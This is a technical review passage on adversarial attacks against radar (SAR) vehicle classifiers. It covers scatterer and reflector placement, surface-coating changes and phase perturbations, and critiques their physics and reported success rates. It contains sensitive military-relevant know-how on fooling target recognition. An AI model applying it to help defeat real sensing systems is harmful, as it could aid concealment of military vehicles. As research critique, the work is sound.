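Peng and colleagues compared SMGAA with pixel attacks, before and after disturbing the attacked images. The table shows success rates averaged over the eight networks. Limits were matched to one scatterer for all attacks except DeepFool, which has no fixed limit.

| Attack | Undisturbed (%) | Added noise (%) | Gaussian filter (%) | Median filter (%) |
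|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMGAA, one scatterer | 53.7 | 53.7 | 43.0 | 40.1 |
| PGD, L-infinity limit | 42.4 | 30.2 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| PGD, limited number of pixels | 65.6 | 64.9 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| DeepFool | 96.1 | 30.5 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| Speckle-Variant Attack, L2 limit | 80.0 | 79.5 | 77.0 | 69.2 |

The filters removed most of the effect of PGD and DeepFool but only about a quarter of SMGAA's. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, so it removes isolated bright pixels but keeps a peak several pixels wide.

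The comparison with ordinary PGD is not very fair, however. PGD's limit on each pixel was the *average* change that a scatterer makes across the whole image, which is 0.82/255 for an 88-by-88 crop. Even if PGD changes every pixel by this amount, the L2 norm of its perturbation is only 0.28, compared with 2.87 for the scatterer. The sum of its squared changes is then about a hundredth of the scatterer's, so it is not surprising that a filter could remove the perturbation.

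The Speckle-Variant Attack had the same L2 budget as the scatterer and did better before and after every disturbance. When the limits were matched to three scatterers, SMGAA was slightly ahead on undisturbed images, at 87.2 per cent against 85.6, but behind after median filtering, at 62.7 against 77.0. The published update rule for this version of the Speckle-Variant Attack smooths the gradient with a Gaussian, confines it to a mask and includes no scattering model. SMGAA's resistance to filtering therefore probably comes more from the size and smoothness of its changes than from their resemblance to radar echoes. The added noise was weak, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and Peng and colleagues did not test multiplicative speckle.

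The scattering model made a clearer difference to defence. A-ConvNet correctly classified only 8.1 per cent of images with three scatterers. Adversarial training with PGD raised this to 10.9 per cent, while training with scatterers raised it to 46.3 per cent. But training with scatterers also made the network more vulnerable to PGD, reducing its accuracy under that attack from 41.9 to 13.4 per cent.

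### Adding amplitudes is not adding echoes

The Fourier transform is linear, so if the processor turns the vehicle's echoes into the complex image z and the scatterer's echoes into w, it turns their sum into z + w. Peng and colleagues cite this linearity when they state that adding the scatterer's image to the vehicle's image is equivalent to adding the radar signals. That is true of complex images, but SMGAA adds the magnitudes |z| and |w|, and taking a magnitude is not a linear operation.

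Suppose the existing echo in a pixel, whether from clutter or from the vehicle, has amplitude 0.50. The attacker adds a scatterer with amplitude 0.18, the value that Peng and colleagues use to illustrate their clipping step. If the phases of the two echoes differ by θ, the radar records

|0.50 + 0.18·e^(iθ)| = √(0.50² + 0.18² + 2 · 0.50 · 0.18 · cos θ).

| Phase difference θ | Recorded amplitude | Change |
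|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.68 | +2.7 dB |
| 45° | 0.64 | +2.1 dB |
| 90° | 0.53 | +0.5 dB |
| 135° | 0.39 | −2.1 dB |
| 180° | 0.32 | −3.9 dB |

SMGAA always uses 0.68, the upper end of this range. If all phase differences are equally likely, the mean amplitude is 0.516, so the average increase is 0.016 instead of the 0.18 that SMGAA adds. For 44 per cent of phase differences, the new reflector makes the pixel darker.

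The method correctly models the scatterers' interference with each other, because it adds their complex echoes before taking the magnitude. It omits only their interference with the original scene. This omission also affects one of the sensitivity tests. Peng and colleagues tried all five possible values of α and found that the success rate of one scatterer stayed the same, which they attribute to α's small effect on the image. But the factor i^α in the formula also rotates the phase. Changing α from 1 to −1 rotates it by 180 degrees, which could reduce the pixel in the example from 0.68 to 0.32. The method hides this effect because it takes the magnitude of the scatterers' combined echo before adding it to the image.

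The error is small when the new echo is much stronger than the old one. Adding a scatterer of amplitude 0.50 to a grass pixel of 0.03 gives between 0.47 and 0.53, so the amplitude sum of 0.53 is a good approximation. The approximation is even better in the vehicle's shadow, where there is hardly any existing echo, and worst on the vehicle itself, where the old and new echoes often have similar strengths.

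Adding amplitudes can also fail on the grass around a strong reflector. Suppose the grass has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.03 and a side lobe there has an amplitude of 0.018. Because the phases there are random, the intensities add on average, and the mean intensity rises by 1.3 dB. Adding amplitudes raises it by 3.8 dB. The simulated attack therefore brightens the surroundings more than a real reflector would. It also never darkens a pixel, which a real reflector sometimes does.

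### An attacker who does not know the phase

To use the 0.68 in the example, an attacker would have to position the reflector precisely along the radar's line of sight relative to the source of the existing echo. At MSTAR's wavelength, moving the reflector 7.8 mm in that direction changes the phase difference from 0 to 180 degrees, so keeping the difference within 45 degrees of the ideal value requires an accuracy of about 2 mm.

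The radar's distance matters less, because it shifts the phases of both echoes equally. At a given viewing angle, the phase difference between a bolted-on reflector and a nearby corner of the hull depends mainly on the vehicle's geometry. The vehicle's owner could measure this difference with another radar or try to simulate it. But if the reflector and corner are 0.3 m apart across the line of sight, turning the vehicle by 1.5 degrees reverses their phase relation. Successive MSTAR images are about one degree apart, so a reflector that brightens a pixel in one image may darken it in the next or the one after. To predict the phase of an echo from grass, the attacker would need a complex image taken from almost exactly the flight path that the victim's radar will later use.

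A more cautious attacker could search for a scatterer that works at most phases. If w is the scatterer's complex image, the goal would be to maximise

average over θ of loss(|z + e^(iθ)·w|, y),

with a separate random θ for each scatterer. This resembles the average over speckle patterns in the Speckle-Variant Attack, and it requires images that still contain their phase. The resulting success rate would probably be lower than SMGAA's, at least for scatterers on the vehicle. It need not be lower for every image, because a real reflector can also weaken a feature that the network relies on.

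### Scatterers confined to the vehicle

Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, object to SMGAA's use of the shadow. Little of the radar's signal reaches the ground there, so a reflector would be almost invisible. The shadow also moves when the viewing direction changes, and a reflector on the ground does not travel with the vehicle. Their On-Target Scatterer Attack uses the same scattering model but adds a term to the objective that rewards positions on the vehicle:

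S(x, y) = min(Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ²/2σ²), 0.5),

where dⱼ is the distance from the scatterer to the jth pixel of the vehicle and σ is 0.4 pixels. The score is constant on the vehicle, so it doesn't favour one part over another, and it drops to about a tenth of its maximum within half a pixel of the edge. If the search moves a scatterer just off the vehicle, the slope of the score pulls it back. Two pixels away, the slope is almost zero, so the search has to correct a stray scatterer early.

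Ye and colleagues attacked nine networks on 100 MSTAR images and reported much higher success rates than SMGAA's. Before measuring success, however, they deleted every scatterer that was not on the vehicle. This removed part of SMGAA's perturbation, because its search was not constrained to the vehicle and had placed many scatterers in the shadow. The experiment shows the benefit of including the constraint in the search, but not that scatterers on the vehicle work as well as scatterers that may go anywhere.

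The radar beam would not reach a reflector lying on the ground in a target's shadow, but a pole could raise the reflector into the beam. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a tank 2.3 m high casts a shadow about 8.6 m long. Three metres behind the tank, the beam passes 1.5 m above the ground. A reflector on a pole of that height would appear in the image about 0.4 m closer to the radar than its true position, still inside the shadow. The setup would be awkward to build and would work only for a narrow range of viewing directions.

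Ye and colleagues add the scatterer's image to a greyscale MSTAR image, so they too combine the echoes after the phase is gone. This is a bigger problem under their constraint, which moves the scatterers from the shadow, where adding amplitudes is nearly correct, to the vehicle, where interference can reverse the intended change.

*SAIPAS* addresses the attacker's uncertainty about direction. The attack places four corner reflectors, each 0.3 m across, on or near the vehicle, facing directions 90 degrees apart. Each returns a strong echo over about 90 degrees of azimuth, unlike the long edges that SMGAA has to aim to within a degree. A genetic algorithm chooses the 13 numbers that set the reflectors' positions and orientations, based on the average loss over views from all sides. The attack fooled A-ConvNet on 69.1 per cent of images, compared with 7.4 per cent for reflectors with random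 parameters and the same coverage. With eight reflectors, the attack's success rate rose to 82.2 per cent.

*SAIPAS* simulates 15 reflection paths within each corner reflector and passes the resulting signal through a complex-valued imaging process. As described, the simulation then takes the magnitude, which discards the phase, and adds the result to the clean image. The paper justifies this by the linearity of the processing. Its stated limitations include multiple reflections between the hull and the reflectors, and parts of the vehicle that might block the beam, but not the missing phase. The search already averages over many views, so it could also average over phases without changing its basic design.

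In *SAIPAS*, a single reflector reached a success rate of up to 99.2 per cent when the attacker knew the direction exactly, measured on the same image that the search had used. With an uncertainty of 45 degrees either way, the rate was 47.3 per cent. The earlier scatterer attacks also optimise for one known view, so their success rates are closer to the first case. According to the paper, nobody has yet demonstrated such an attack physically against a SAR system.

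### Changing the surface instead of adding a reflector

Other researchers start from a three-dimensional model of the vehicle and simulate the whole image. In *Physics-Oriented Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Target Recognition*, Cui, Guo and colleagues (2023) first identify the regions that a classifier depends on, then place scatterers there and adjust their electromagnetic properties, structure and texture. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on simulated images from 100 to 14.4 per cent.

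*SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) keeps the vehicle's shape and changes how strongly its surface reflects. The vehicle model consists of thousands of small flat faces, each with one coefficient for mirror-like reflection and another for diffuse scattering. The attack hides parts of the vehicle by making them reflect more like the ground. It replaces each vehicle coefficient F_v with a mixture (1 − a)F_v + aF_g, where F_g is the coefficient of the surrounding ground, and searches for the values of a that raise the loss. The simulator, RaySAR, traces rays from the radar to the surface and back but provides no gradients, so the researchers estimate them by changing a twentieth of the faces at a time and measuring the change in the loss.

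The attack's success against a ResNet50 trained on similar simulations depended strongly on the vehicle. The network's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 0 for the BRDM-2, an armoured scout car, and to 16.7 per cent for the T-72 tank. It fell only to 80.6 per cent for the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft vehicle and did not fall for the BTR-60 armoured carrier. Each figure comes from 36 views. Success also varied with viewing direction. Across ten networks, the altered T-72 fooled the classifier on 84.2 per cent of views in one 60-degree sector and 48.0 per cent in another.

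*SAR-AE-SFP* classifies SMGAA and the on-target attack as pseudo-physical because they start from a finished image. It describes its own method as optimising the "coherent energy accumulation" of the echo, but its reflection formulas contain only real intensities, without phase. The RaySAR simulator, in its original form, adds up the intensities that fall into each pixel. Auer, who developed it, says the approach focuses on correct geometry and leaves out physical and speckle effects. *SAR-AE-SFP* thus combines echoes before the final image exists, but those echoes contain no phase information.

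For amplitudes of 0.50 and 0.18, adding intensities gives √(0.25 + 0.0324) = 0.53. This is the root-mean-square amplitude over all phase differences, so it is a sensible estimate of the average over many views. But it leaves out interference, which could make the amplitude recorded in any single view anything from 0.32 to 0.68.

*SAR-PATT* (2024), published in December of that year, also uses RaySAR but makes the search easier. The ray tracer first produces a list of points, each with a position and an intensity between 0 and 1. A differentiable program turns these points into an image, so the attacker can compute ordinary gradients with respect to their intensities. The search minimises

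‖x′ − x‖² + H(y′, F(x′)),

where x and x′ are the original and changed intensities, y′ is the most probable wrong class, F(x′) is the network's prediction for the resulting image and H is the cross-entropy loss. The first term keeps the changes small, and the method discards those that are too small to matter. It then finds the face of the model nearest to each changed point and solves for the scattering coefficient that would produce the desired intensity there. If several points belong to one face, only the point with the largest change determines the coefficient.

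This last step makes the attack less effective. When the researchers rendered the altered models again, the average success rate over six networks fell from 99.0 to 97.9 per cent for a car with many small faces, and from 77.1 to 67.0 per cent for a jeep with fewer faces. The paper calls the results after re-rendering physical-world results, but they too come from RaySAR. The attacked classes (the car, the jeep and a van) were the only simulated ones in the data set, and the other ten contained measured MSTAR images. A network could have learned to recognise these three partly by differences between simulated and measured images, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a measured tank.

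Like *SAR-AE-SFP*, *SAR-PATT* works with intensities and ignores interference. It proposes absorbing materials where the scattering coefficient should fall and corner reflectors where it should rise. If one echo dominates a pixel, an absorbing coating that weakens it will darken the pixel whatever the echo's phase. Where echoes partly cancel, however, a coating can brighten the pixel. For example, if two echoes with amplitudes 0.50 and 0.18 have opposite phases, absorbing the weaker one raises the pixel's amplitude from 0.32 to 0.50. A corner reflector adds a new echo, which may brighten or darken the pixel depending on its phase relative to the existing echoes.

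## What phase tells a target classifier

In the reflector attacks, phase determines whether a new echo brightens or darkens a pixel. An attacker with access to the finished complex image could instead keep every amplitude and change only the phases. This can work only if the classifier receives the phase and relies on it.

### Phase changes before and after image formation

A phase-only change multiplies each complex pixel z by e^(iψ), where the angle ψ may differ from pixel to pixel. An amplitude classifier receives |z·e^(iψ)| = |z|, so its output stays the same whatever angles the attacker chooses. Rotating the grass pixel −0.03 + 0.04i by half a circle gives 0.03 − 0.04i, and both enter the network as 0.05. The gradient of the loss with respect to every phase is zero, so a gradient attack has no direction in which to change the phase.

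This assumes that the program takes the amplitude straight away. If it first resamples or smooths the complex image, it adds neighbouring pixels as complex numbers. Two neighbouring pixels of 0.05 average to 0.05, but they average to zero if an attacker shifts the phase of one by 180 degrees.

Image formation also sums complex numbers, so the protection ends if the attacker changes the phases of the echo samples. Suppose a processor turns two samples, s₁ and s₂, into two pixels, s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂. If both samples are 1, the pixel amplitudes are 2 and 0. Changing only the phase of s₂ by 180° swaps the pixel amplitudes, and changing it by 90° instead makes both about 1.41.

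In a real collection, tiny target movements can change the amplitude image by shifting the phase of the echoes. Suppose a vehicle vibrates several times during the radar's pass, moving half a millimetre either way along the line of sight. At MSTAR's wavelength, the phase of its echoes swings by 0.2 radians either way. The processor then places a copy on each side of every echo, with about a tenth of the echo's amplitude. A corner with an amplitude of 0.80 produces copies at 0.08, well above grass at 0.03, and an amplitude classifier's input includes them like any other echo.

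### Where phase is random and where it has structure

Radar engineers usually discard the phase of single-channel images. El-Darymli, McGuire and colleagues, in *Rethinking the phase in single-channel SAR imagery*, trace this practice to the assumption of fully developed speckle, in which many random echoes share each cell. El-Darymli, Moloney and colleagues (2014), in *On circularity/noncircularity in single-channel synthetic aperture radar imagery*, state the condition more precisely: phase is irrelevant only if the complex pixel value is second-order circular. For a variable with mean zero, this means that the average of z² is zero. On even grass the real and imaginary parts have equal variance and no correlation, so

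E[z²] = E[x²] − E[y²] + 2i·E[xy] = 0.

A steady echo c adds c² to this average. Over a vehicle with a few dominant echoes, these terms will seldom cancel.

A histogram of the phases can miss such structure. Viger (2025), in *Synthetic Aperture Radar Information Extraction and Phase Characterization via Complex-Valued Neural Networks*, found that the phases in an example image from a Capella Space satellite were nearly uniformly distributed, but that the change in phase from one pixel to the next showed features and edges. Within the peak of a single strong echo, neighbouring pixels have nearly the same phase, apart from a steady slope that depends on the processor. Where many echoes of similar strength combine, the phase varies irregularly.

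The phase relation between two corners of a vehicle is much harder to use because, like the relation between an added reflector and the hull, it changes quickly with the viewing angle. If the corners are 3 m apart across the line of sight, a one-degree change in viewing angle shifts their relative phase by more than three full turns, so a network can hardly learn this relation from MSTAR's views. The absolute phase of one echo is no easier to interpret. In the scattering model behind SMGAA, a corner and a sphere differ in phase by a quarter turn, but moving either one by 3.9 mm shifts its phase by the same amount.

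In *Impact of phase information on radar automatic target recognition*, Moore (2016) used scattering models to measure how much phase helps in estimating a target's features from noisy signals. Moore also classified simple target shapes from one-dimensional radar returns, and keeping the phase improved the results under all three methods of assessment. This supports the view that phase contains usable information, though classifying a few idealised shapes is much easier than classifying ten vehicles on grass.

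Phase is more informative when the radar records several polarisation channels, which differ in the orientation of the wave's electric field. The echoes in two channels come from the same objects at the same distances, so subtracting one phase from the other cancels the unknown distance. With horizontal and vertical polarisation, an ideal three-plate corner returns echoes in phase, and an ideal two-plate corner returns them half a turn apart. *Detecting Changes in Fully Polarimetric SAR Imagery with Statistical Information Theory* (Nascimento, Frery and Cintra, 2018) uses a standard model in which the complex covariance matrix of the channels contains all the information needed to characterise the echoes.

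For two channels z₁ and z₂, the relevant part of that matrix is the complex correlation coefficient

γ = E[z₁z₂*] / √(E|z₁|² · E|z₂|²),

where the star reverses the sign of the phase. *Amplitude and Phase Statistics of Multi-look SAR Complex Interferogram* cites the finding that γ completely determines the statistics of the phase difference. For single-look speckle, the difference lies within 90 degrees of the angle of γ with probability (1 + |γ|)/2. That is 95 per cent for |γ| = 0.9, compared with 50 per cent for unrelated channels. MSTAR has only one polarisation channel, so experiments on it cannot measure this benefit.

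The same formula applies to neighbouring pixels. In the MSTAR processor that Peng and colleagues simulated, weighting the samples equally gives adjacent grass pixels a correlation of 0.42, so their phases lie within 90 degrees of each other 71 per cent of the time. The processor creates this pattern, which is the same behind every vehicle.

### SurReal's comparison of input forms

In *SurReal*, Chakraborty, Wang and Yu (2019) compared several ways of giving complex MSTAR images to a network. They trained an ordinary convolutional network of about 530,000 parameters on four input forms, and their own complex-valued network of 44,826 parameters. Their network measures the distance between two complex numbers by the ratio of their amplitudes and the difference of their phases. Multiplying both numbers by the same complex factor leaves this distance unchanged. In a further test, they divided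 every pixel by its amplitude, leaving only the phase.

| Input | Network | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | ordinary | 94.46 |
| Real and imaginary parts | ordinary | 89.77 |
| Amplitude and phase | ordinary | 93.51 |
| Real part, imaginary part and amplitude | ordinary | 96.87 |
| Complex values | SurReal | 98.16 |
| Phase alone, as real and imaginary parts | ordinary | 45.98 |
| Phase alone | SurReal | 97.00 |

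Amplitude alone gave higher accuracy than either two-channel form in the ordinary network. The three forms that include phase contain the same information, since each can be calculated from the others, yet their accuracies differ by seven points. The form of the input therefore mattered more than whether it included phase. For example, a phase channel has an artificial jump because 179 and −179 degrees are almost the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the scale.

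The ranking also depends on the uneven class sizes, since nearly half of the images belong to one class. The amplitude network recognised that class 99.2 per cent of the time and another class only 22.2 per cent. Amplitude alone no longer ranks first if every class counts equally, with average accuracies of 87.2 per cent for amplitude, 87.8 for real and imaginary parts, and 89.5 for amplitude with phase.

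Given phase alone, the ordinary network assigned every image to the largest class, so its accuracy of 45.98 per cent is that class's share of the data. The complex-valued network's accuracy of 97.00 per cent shows that the phases contain enough information to separate the classes. However, removing the amplitudes does not remove all the information in them. Each known phase θ gives a linear equation for the echo samples, because the imaginary part of z·e^(−iθ) must be zero, where z is the pixel's complex value. A full image of 128 by 128 pixels gives 16,384 such equations for 14,450 unknown real numbers, which is generally enough to recover the amplitudes up to a common scale. Chakraborty and colleagues used crops of 100 by 100 pixels, which don't give enough equations for that, but their phases still contain clues to the amplitudes. For example, the phase changes abruptly around a nearly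 black point in the speckle.

The test was easy because the split was random, as in the SRAW experiments. The paper also lists a total of 429 images for the smallest class and 429 in its test set, so the accuracies may include some training images.

Singhal, Xing and Yu (2021), in *Co-domain Symmetry for Complex-Valued Deep Learning*, repeated the comparison with the usual split between depression angles of 17 and 15 degrees. SurReal reached 94.9 per cent, Deep Complex Networks, an earlier complex-valued design, reached 89.1 per cent, and their own network reached 96.1 per cent with only 29,536 parameters. An ordinary network with real and imaginary inputs reached 66.9 per cent, less than the 73 per cent it achieved with 90 per cent of the training data, so its training was probably unstable. They did not test an amplitude-only network, but the eight that Peng and colleagues tested with the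 same two angles reached 96.3 to 98.1 per cent. These results show no accuracy advantage from phase, although most of the amplitude networks were far larger.

In *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested networks on MSTAR with reduced training data and unfamiliar vehicle variants and viewing angles. MSNet, which takes complex images, averaged 80.95 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.30 per cent for A-ConvNet on amplitudes. Network size may also explain part of this difference, since MSNet has 16.75 million parameters and A-ConvNet has 0.08 million. Yang and colleagues criticise complex-valued networks for offering little insight into the role of phase.

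### Is magnitude all you need?

Gunasekar and Rangarajan (2026), in *Magnitude Is All You Need?*, study this question in quantum machine learning, where the input sets some rotations of quantum bits (qubits) and training adjusts others. They simulated the circuits on ordinary computers. Their main design divides the central 64 by 64 pixels into 16 patches, encodes the six brightest pixels in each patch, and passes the measured outputs to a small conventional transformer. A purely quantum version has at most 224 parameters.

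They tested five encodings on three and on eight MSTAR classes. To measure how much phase contributed, they set the phase inputs to zero at test time, without retraining, and recorded the drop in accuracy.

| Encoding | Three classes (%) | Eight classes (%) | Contribution of phase (points, three / eight classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude only | 99.57 | 71.19 | 0.00 / 0.03 |
| Amplitude and phase in separate circuits | 91.00 | 64.45 | 0.07 / −0.03 |
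| Real and imaginary parts | 89.00 | 53.37 | 0.21 / −0.13 |
| Amplitude and phase on the same qubits | 67.49 | 59.10 | 1.30 / −0.60 |
| Purely quantum, amplitude and phase | 70.62 | 37.01 | 11.50 / 21.65 |

Gunasekar and Rangarajan conclude that phase is nearly useless when conventional layers can compensate for its absence, and essential when they cannot. The table is weaker evidence for the first conclusion than it appears. The network with separate circuits was 8.6 points less accurate on three classes than the amplitude-only network, but removing its phase input made almost no difference, so most of the deficit must have come from its training or design. For example, its amplitude encoder had 390 conventional parameters, compared with 3,676 in the amplitude-only network.

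That network also had little phase information to use, because it first averaged the angles over blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The average of 64 independent random angles between 0 and π is close to π/2, with a standard deviation of only 0.11. The averaging therefore removes most of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which contain the structure in single-channel phase.

An amplitude-only network takes no phase input, so removing phase cannot affect it and its entries in the last column should be exactly zero. The paper reports 0.03 points on eight classes and 1.12 in a separate test on ten, and does not explain the nonzero values. Several results also come from single training runs. Differences of about a point are therefore no evidence for or against phase.

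The purely quantum network's large losses are harder to dismiss. On eight classes its accuracy fell from about 37 per cent to 15.36 per cent, close to the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing, which shows that the trained network relied on its phase inputs. The loss does not measure how much information phase adds, because a network trained without phase from the start might have used the amplitudes better. Conventional amplitude networks also reach about 99 per cent on all ten classes, so results from this much weaker network are poor evidence of what phase could add to a strong classifier.

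### Gains on ships and moving vehicles

*CVGG-Net* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an advantage for complex-valued networks in classifying ships. Its network is a complex-valued version of VGG16, a standard convolutional network. On CSRSDD, a set of 1 m resolution images from a Gaofen-3 satellite, it reached 79.57 per cent, against 75.01 for VGG16 and 75.57 for ResNet18. On OpenSARShip, whose images are much coarser, the three networks reached 71.07, 70.05 and 70.75 per cent respectively. Each figure is an average of ten runs.

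Zhao and colleagues also built a small network with five convolutional blocks in a real and a complex version. The complex version scored 77.92 per cent on CSRSDD and 70.89 on OpenSARShip, compared with 73.47 and 69.73 for the real version. This is their closest to an equal comparison, but each complex weight consists of two real numbers, so the complex version probably had about twice as many parameters. A fairer test would retrain the same complex network on images with all phases set to zero. Data preparation may also have affected the scores, because they stored the amplitude images as TIFF files and the complex ones in another format, and do not say whether both kept the same range of brightness.

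The role of phase is clearer when the target moves, because the changing distance changes the phase of the echoes. For a dissertation, Viger inserted simulated moving targets into recorded echo data and trained a complex-valued network and a similar real-valued one to detect them. The dissertation reports that the complex-valued network was 81.4 per cent accurate and the real-valued one 77.0 per cent. Among the tenth of targets that were weakest relative to the clutter, the complex-valued network correctly classified 57.7 per cent more than the real-valued one. The MSTAR vehicles were parked, so this gain is weak evidence that phase helps a network recognise them.

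None of these comparisons isolates the benefit of phase for recognising a stationary vehicle in a single channel. But an attacker can mislead a network that has learned to use phase by perturbing the phase, even if an amplitude classifier would have been just as accurate.

### Harmless phase changes

Some phase changes are unrelated to what is in the scene. The simplest is a constant rotation, which multiplies every pixel by the same e^(iψ). A slight change in the radar's distance from the scene or a different reference phase in the processor causes such a rotation. Singhal and colleagues treat this constant and an overall brightness factor together as an unavoidable ambiguity of the measurement.

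Shifting the phase of the whole input by a constant angle can change a complex-valued network's prediction. A convolution without a bias term is linear, so rotating its input rotates its output by the same angle. A fixed bias removes this property. With a weight of 1 and a bias of 0.1, an input of 0.1 gives 0.2, but the same input after a half turn gives 0. CReLU, the activation function in both DCN and CVGG-Net, sets negative real and negative imaginary parts to zero. It leaves 0.5 + 0.5i unchanged, but returns 0.5i if the input is first rotated by a quarter turn and 0 if it is rotated by a half turn.

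Pooling, which keeps one value from each small neighbourhood, can cause the same problem. CVGG-Net keeps the pixel with the largest product of real and imaginary parts. Zhao and colleagues admit they have no physical explanation for this rule. Given a pixel of amplitude 0.5 at a phase of 0 degrees and one of amplitude 0.3 at 45 degrees, the network keeps the weaker one, because the stronger has no imaginary part. If both phases increase by 45 degrees, it keeps the stronger one.

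Singhal and colleagues replace these steps with versions whose output rotates with their input. One of their layers multiplies one internal value by the conjugate of another, z₁z₂*, so that a rotation common to both cancels. They tested resistance to rotation on photographs encoded as complex numbers, and DCN lost accuracy while their network did not. SurReal is also meant to be unaffected by rotation, but the procedure published in 2019 includes an activation function that sets negative angles to zero, and a rotation changes which angles are negative. Singhal and colleagues describe a version of SurReal without activation functions in its complex-valued layers.

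In a linear phase ramp, the phase increases by the same amount from each pixel to the next. It appears when processors centre the image's spectrum on a different frequency. Shifting the spectrum by half its width reverses the sign of every second pixel but leaves all amplitudes unchanged. A filter that adds two neighbouring pixels inside a bright peak, each with value 0.4, then gives 0 instead of 0.8. The layers of Singhal and colleagues do not prevent this, because they cancel only a rotation that all pixels share.

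Engineers can remove a constant phase rotation before classification by summing the complex pixels and rotating every pixel's phase by the same amount until the sum has phase zero. Averaging the angles themselves is less reliable, since the ordinary average of 179 and −179 degrees is 0, the opposite direction. The sum method can also fail if the image has a phase ramp, which shifts its spectrum. The sum equals the image's zero-frequency component, and in the simulated MSTAR processor, a shift of half the spectrum moves empty frequencies there. The sum is then only rounding error, and its phase is arbitrary. Estimating the centre of the occupied band and removing the ramp first would avoid this.

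Random phase rotations and ramps would be a useful baseline for any attack on phase. If a network's classification changes when only the processor's conventions change, an attack may succeed by exploiting that defect, without altering the features the network has learned to associate with the target.

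## Attacks on networks that take amplitude and phase

Few published attacks on SAR classifiers alter the phase. *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition* (Ruan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) lists 39 digital methods for greyscale images and only two for complex ones. One, from a 2021 master's thesis, trains a complex-valued generative network to produce altered images in the frequency domain. The other, from 2022, moves the values of the image's spectrum to new positions. Moving them all by the same amount would only give the image a phase ramp, which an amplitude classifier cannot detect, but moving them by different amounts changes the amplitudes too.

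*Image Mixing and Gradient Smoothing to Enhance the SAR Image Attack Transferability* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attacks ordinary convolutional networks and treats each image as a pair of arrays, amplitude A and phase φ, but the survey classifies this method as a greyscale attack. *Plural Adversarial Sample Generation Method for SAR-ATR System* (Zhang and Xiong, 2024) attacks complex-valued networks.

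### Mixing in another class

Image Mixing and Gradient Smoothing (IMGS) extends MI-FGSM, the iterated attack with momentum. In each round it picks a random image from another class and adds part of that image's amplitude A_rd and phase φ_rd to the current one:

(A_mixed, φ_mixed) = (A + δ₁·A_rd, φ + δ₂·φ_rd).

The phase rate δ₂ is usually higher than the amplitude rate δ₁. The method then multiplies the mixed image by several factors γ, computes the gradient of the loss for each copy with the original label, and averages the gradients. It uses the mixed images only to find the perturbation. A change that raises the loss on all of them should depend less on the particular substitute network. Admix, an attack on photographs, works in much the same way but uses several other images per round. Xu and colleagues use only one because of the noise in SAR images.

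Adding a fraction of another phase has no physical counterpart. Two overlapping scenes would give z + δ·z_rd, in which the stronger echo largely determines the phase of the sum. In the IMGS formula, the phase of a nearly black pixel counts as much as that of a vehicle corner. The result also depends on how the program stores angles. If the original phase is 10 degrees, the other is 350 degrees and δ₂ is 0.5, the mixed phase is 185 degrees. If the program stores the second angle as −10 degrees, which is the same direction, the mixed phase is 5 degrees, which is the opposite direction to 185.

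The factors γ cause a similar problem. Halving every amplitude only darkens the image, but halving every phase reduces a 180-degree difference between two pixels to 90 degrees, so their values no longer cancel when added.

The attack may still work despite this. On grass the other image's phases are random, so with angles stored from −180 to 180 degrees, phase mixing adds a random angle of up to 180·δ₂ degrees in either direction. This disturbance is crude, but crude noise also helped the substitute models that Peng and colleagues used. Xu and colleagues varied each rate from 0 to 0.5, with ResNet-18 as the substitute. Success rates on their four networks ranged from about 75 to 100 per cent as the amplitude rate changed, and from about 50 to 100 per cent as the phase rate changed. The search therefore seems more sensitive to the phase rate.

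### A filter for noisy gradients

Xu and colleagues argue that speckle disrupts the calculation of gradients. Before each step they pass the averaged gradient g through a local mean square error (LMSE) filter, which replaces the value at each pixel with

ω·g + (1 − ω)·μ, where ω = σ² / (σ² + μ²),

and μ and σ² are the local mean and variance. The form resembles the Lee filter in TBAA, except that TBAA filters the image and IMGS the gradient.

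With this weight, the filter changes the gradient least where it is noisiest. If the nine values in a 3-by-3 window are random with mean zero, μ² is typically an eighth of σ², so ω is about 0.9 and the centre value hardly changes. If the eight outer values are +1 and the centre is −1, μ is 0.78 and ω is 0.40, and the centre becomes +0.08. With a second −1 in the window, the centre stays negative, at −0.52. The attack's step uses only the sign of the accumulated gradient, so the filter mainly affects the step by flipping the sign of isolated pixels whose neighbours share the opposite sign.

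A plain local mean or median smooths much more. The table compares their success rates in three of the tests.

| Filter | ResNet-18 to Inception-ResNet-v2 (%) | Inception-v3 to Inception-ResNet-v2 (%) | Inception-v3, white-box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4 | 80.1 | 93.2 |
| LMSE | 85.2 | 80.3 | 93.2 |
| Local mean | 84.1 | 78.1 | 87.2 |
| Local median | 84.6 | 79.3 | 89.4 |

The LMSE filter's largest gain was 1.8 points, in the transfer from ResNet-18 to Inception-ResNet-v2. Its average gain over the six transfer tests from ResNet-18 and Inception-v3 was 1.0 point. All six gains were positive, so the filter probably helps a little. This does not confirm that speckle is the reason, because smoothing the gradient also helps attacks on photographs. If speckle is the cause, the gain should shrink on images with many looks.

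### Transfer between network families

The four comparison attacks were all developed for photographs. They are Admix; DIM, which uses the random resizing of DI-FGSM; TIM, which uses the gradient blurring of TI; and SIM, which averages gradients over dimmed copies of the image. The table gives success rates on MSTAR for six of the twelve transfer pairs.

| Substitute and victim | DIM | TIM | SIM | Admix | IMGS |
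|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to Inception-v3 | 75.8 | 78.1 | 78.2 | 76.6 | 83.2 |
| ResNet-18 to Inception-ResNet-v2 | 71.1 | 73.7 | 78.6 | 74.3 | 85.2 |
| ResNet-50 to Inception-ResNet-v2 | 70.6 | 71.2 | 75.7 | 74.8 | 82.9 |
| Inception-v3 to ResNet-18 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 75.9 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Inception-v3 to Inception-ResNet-v2 | 66.4 | 71.4 | 68.0 | 79.4 | 80.3 |
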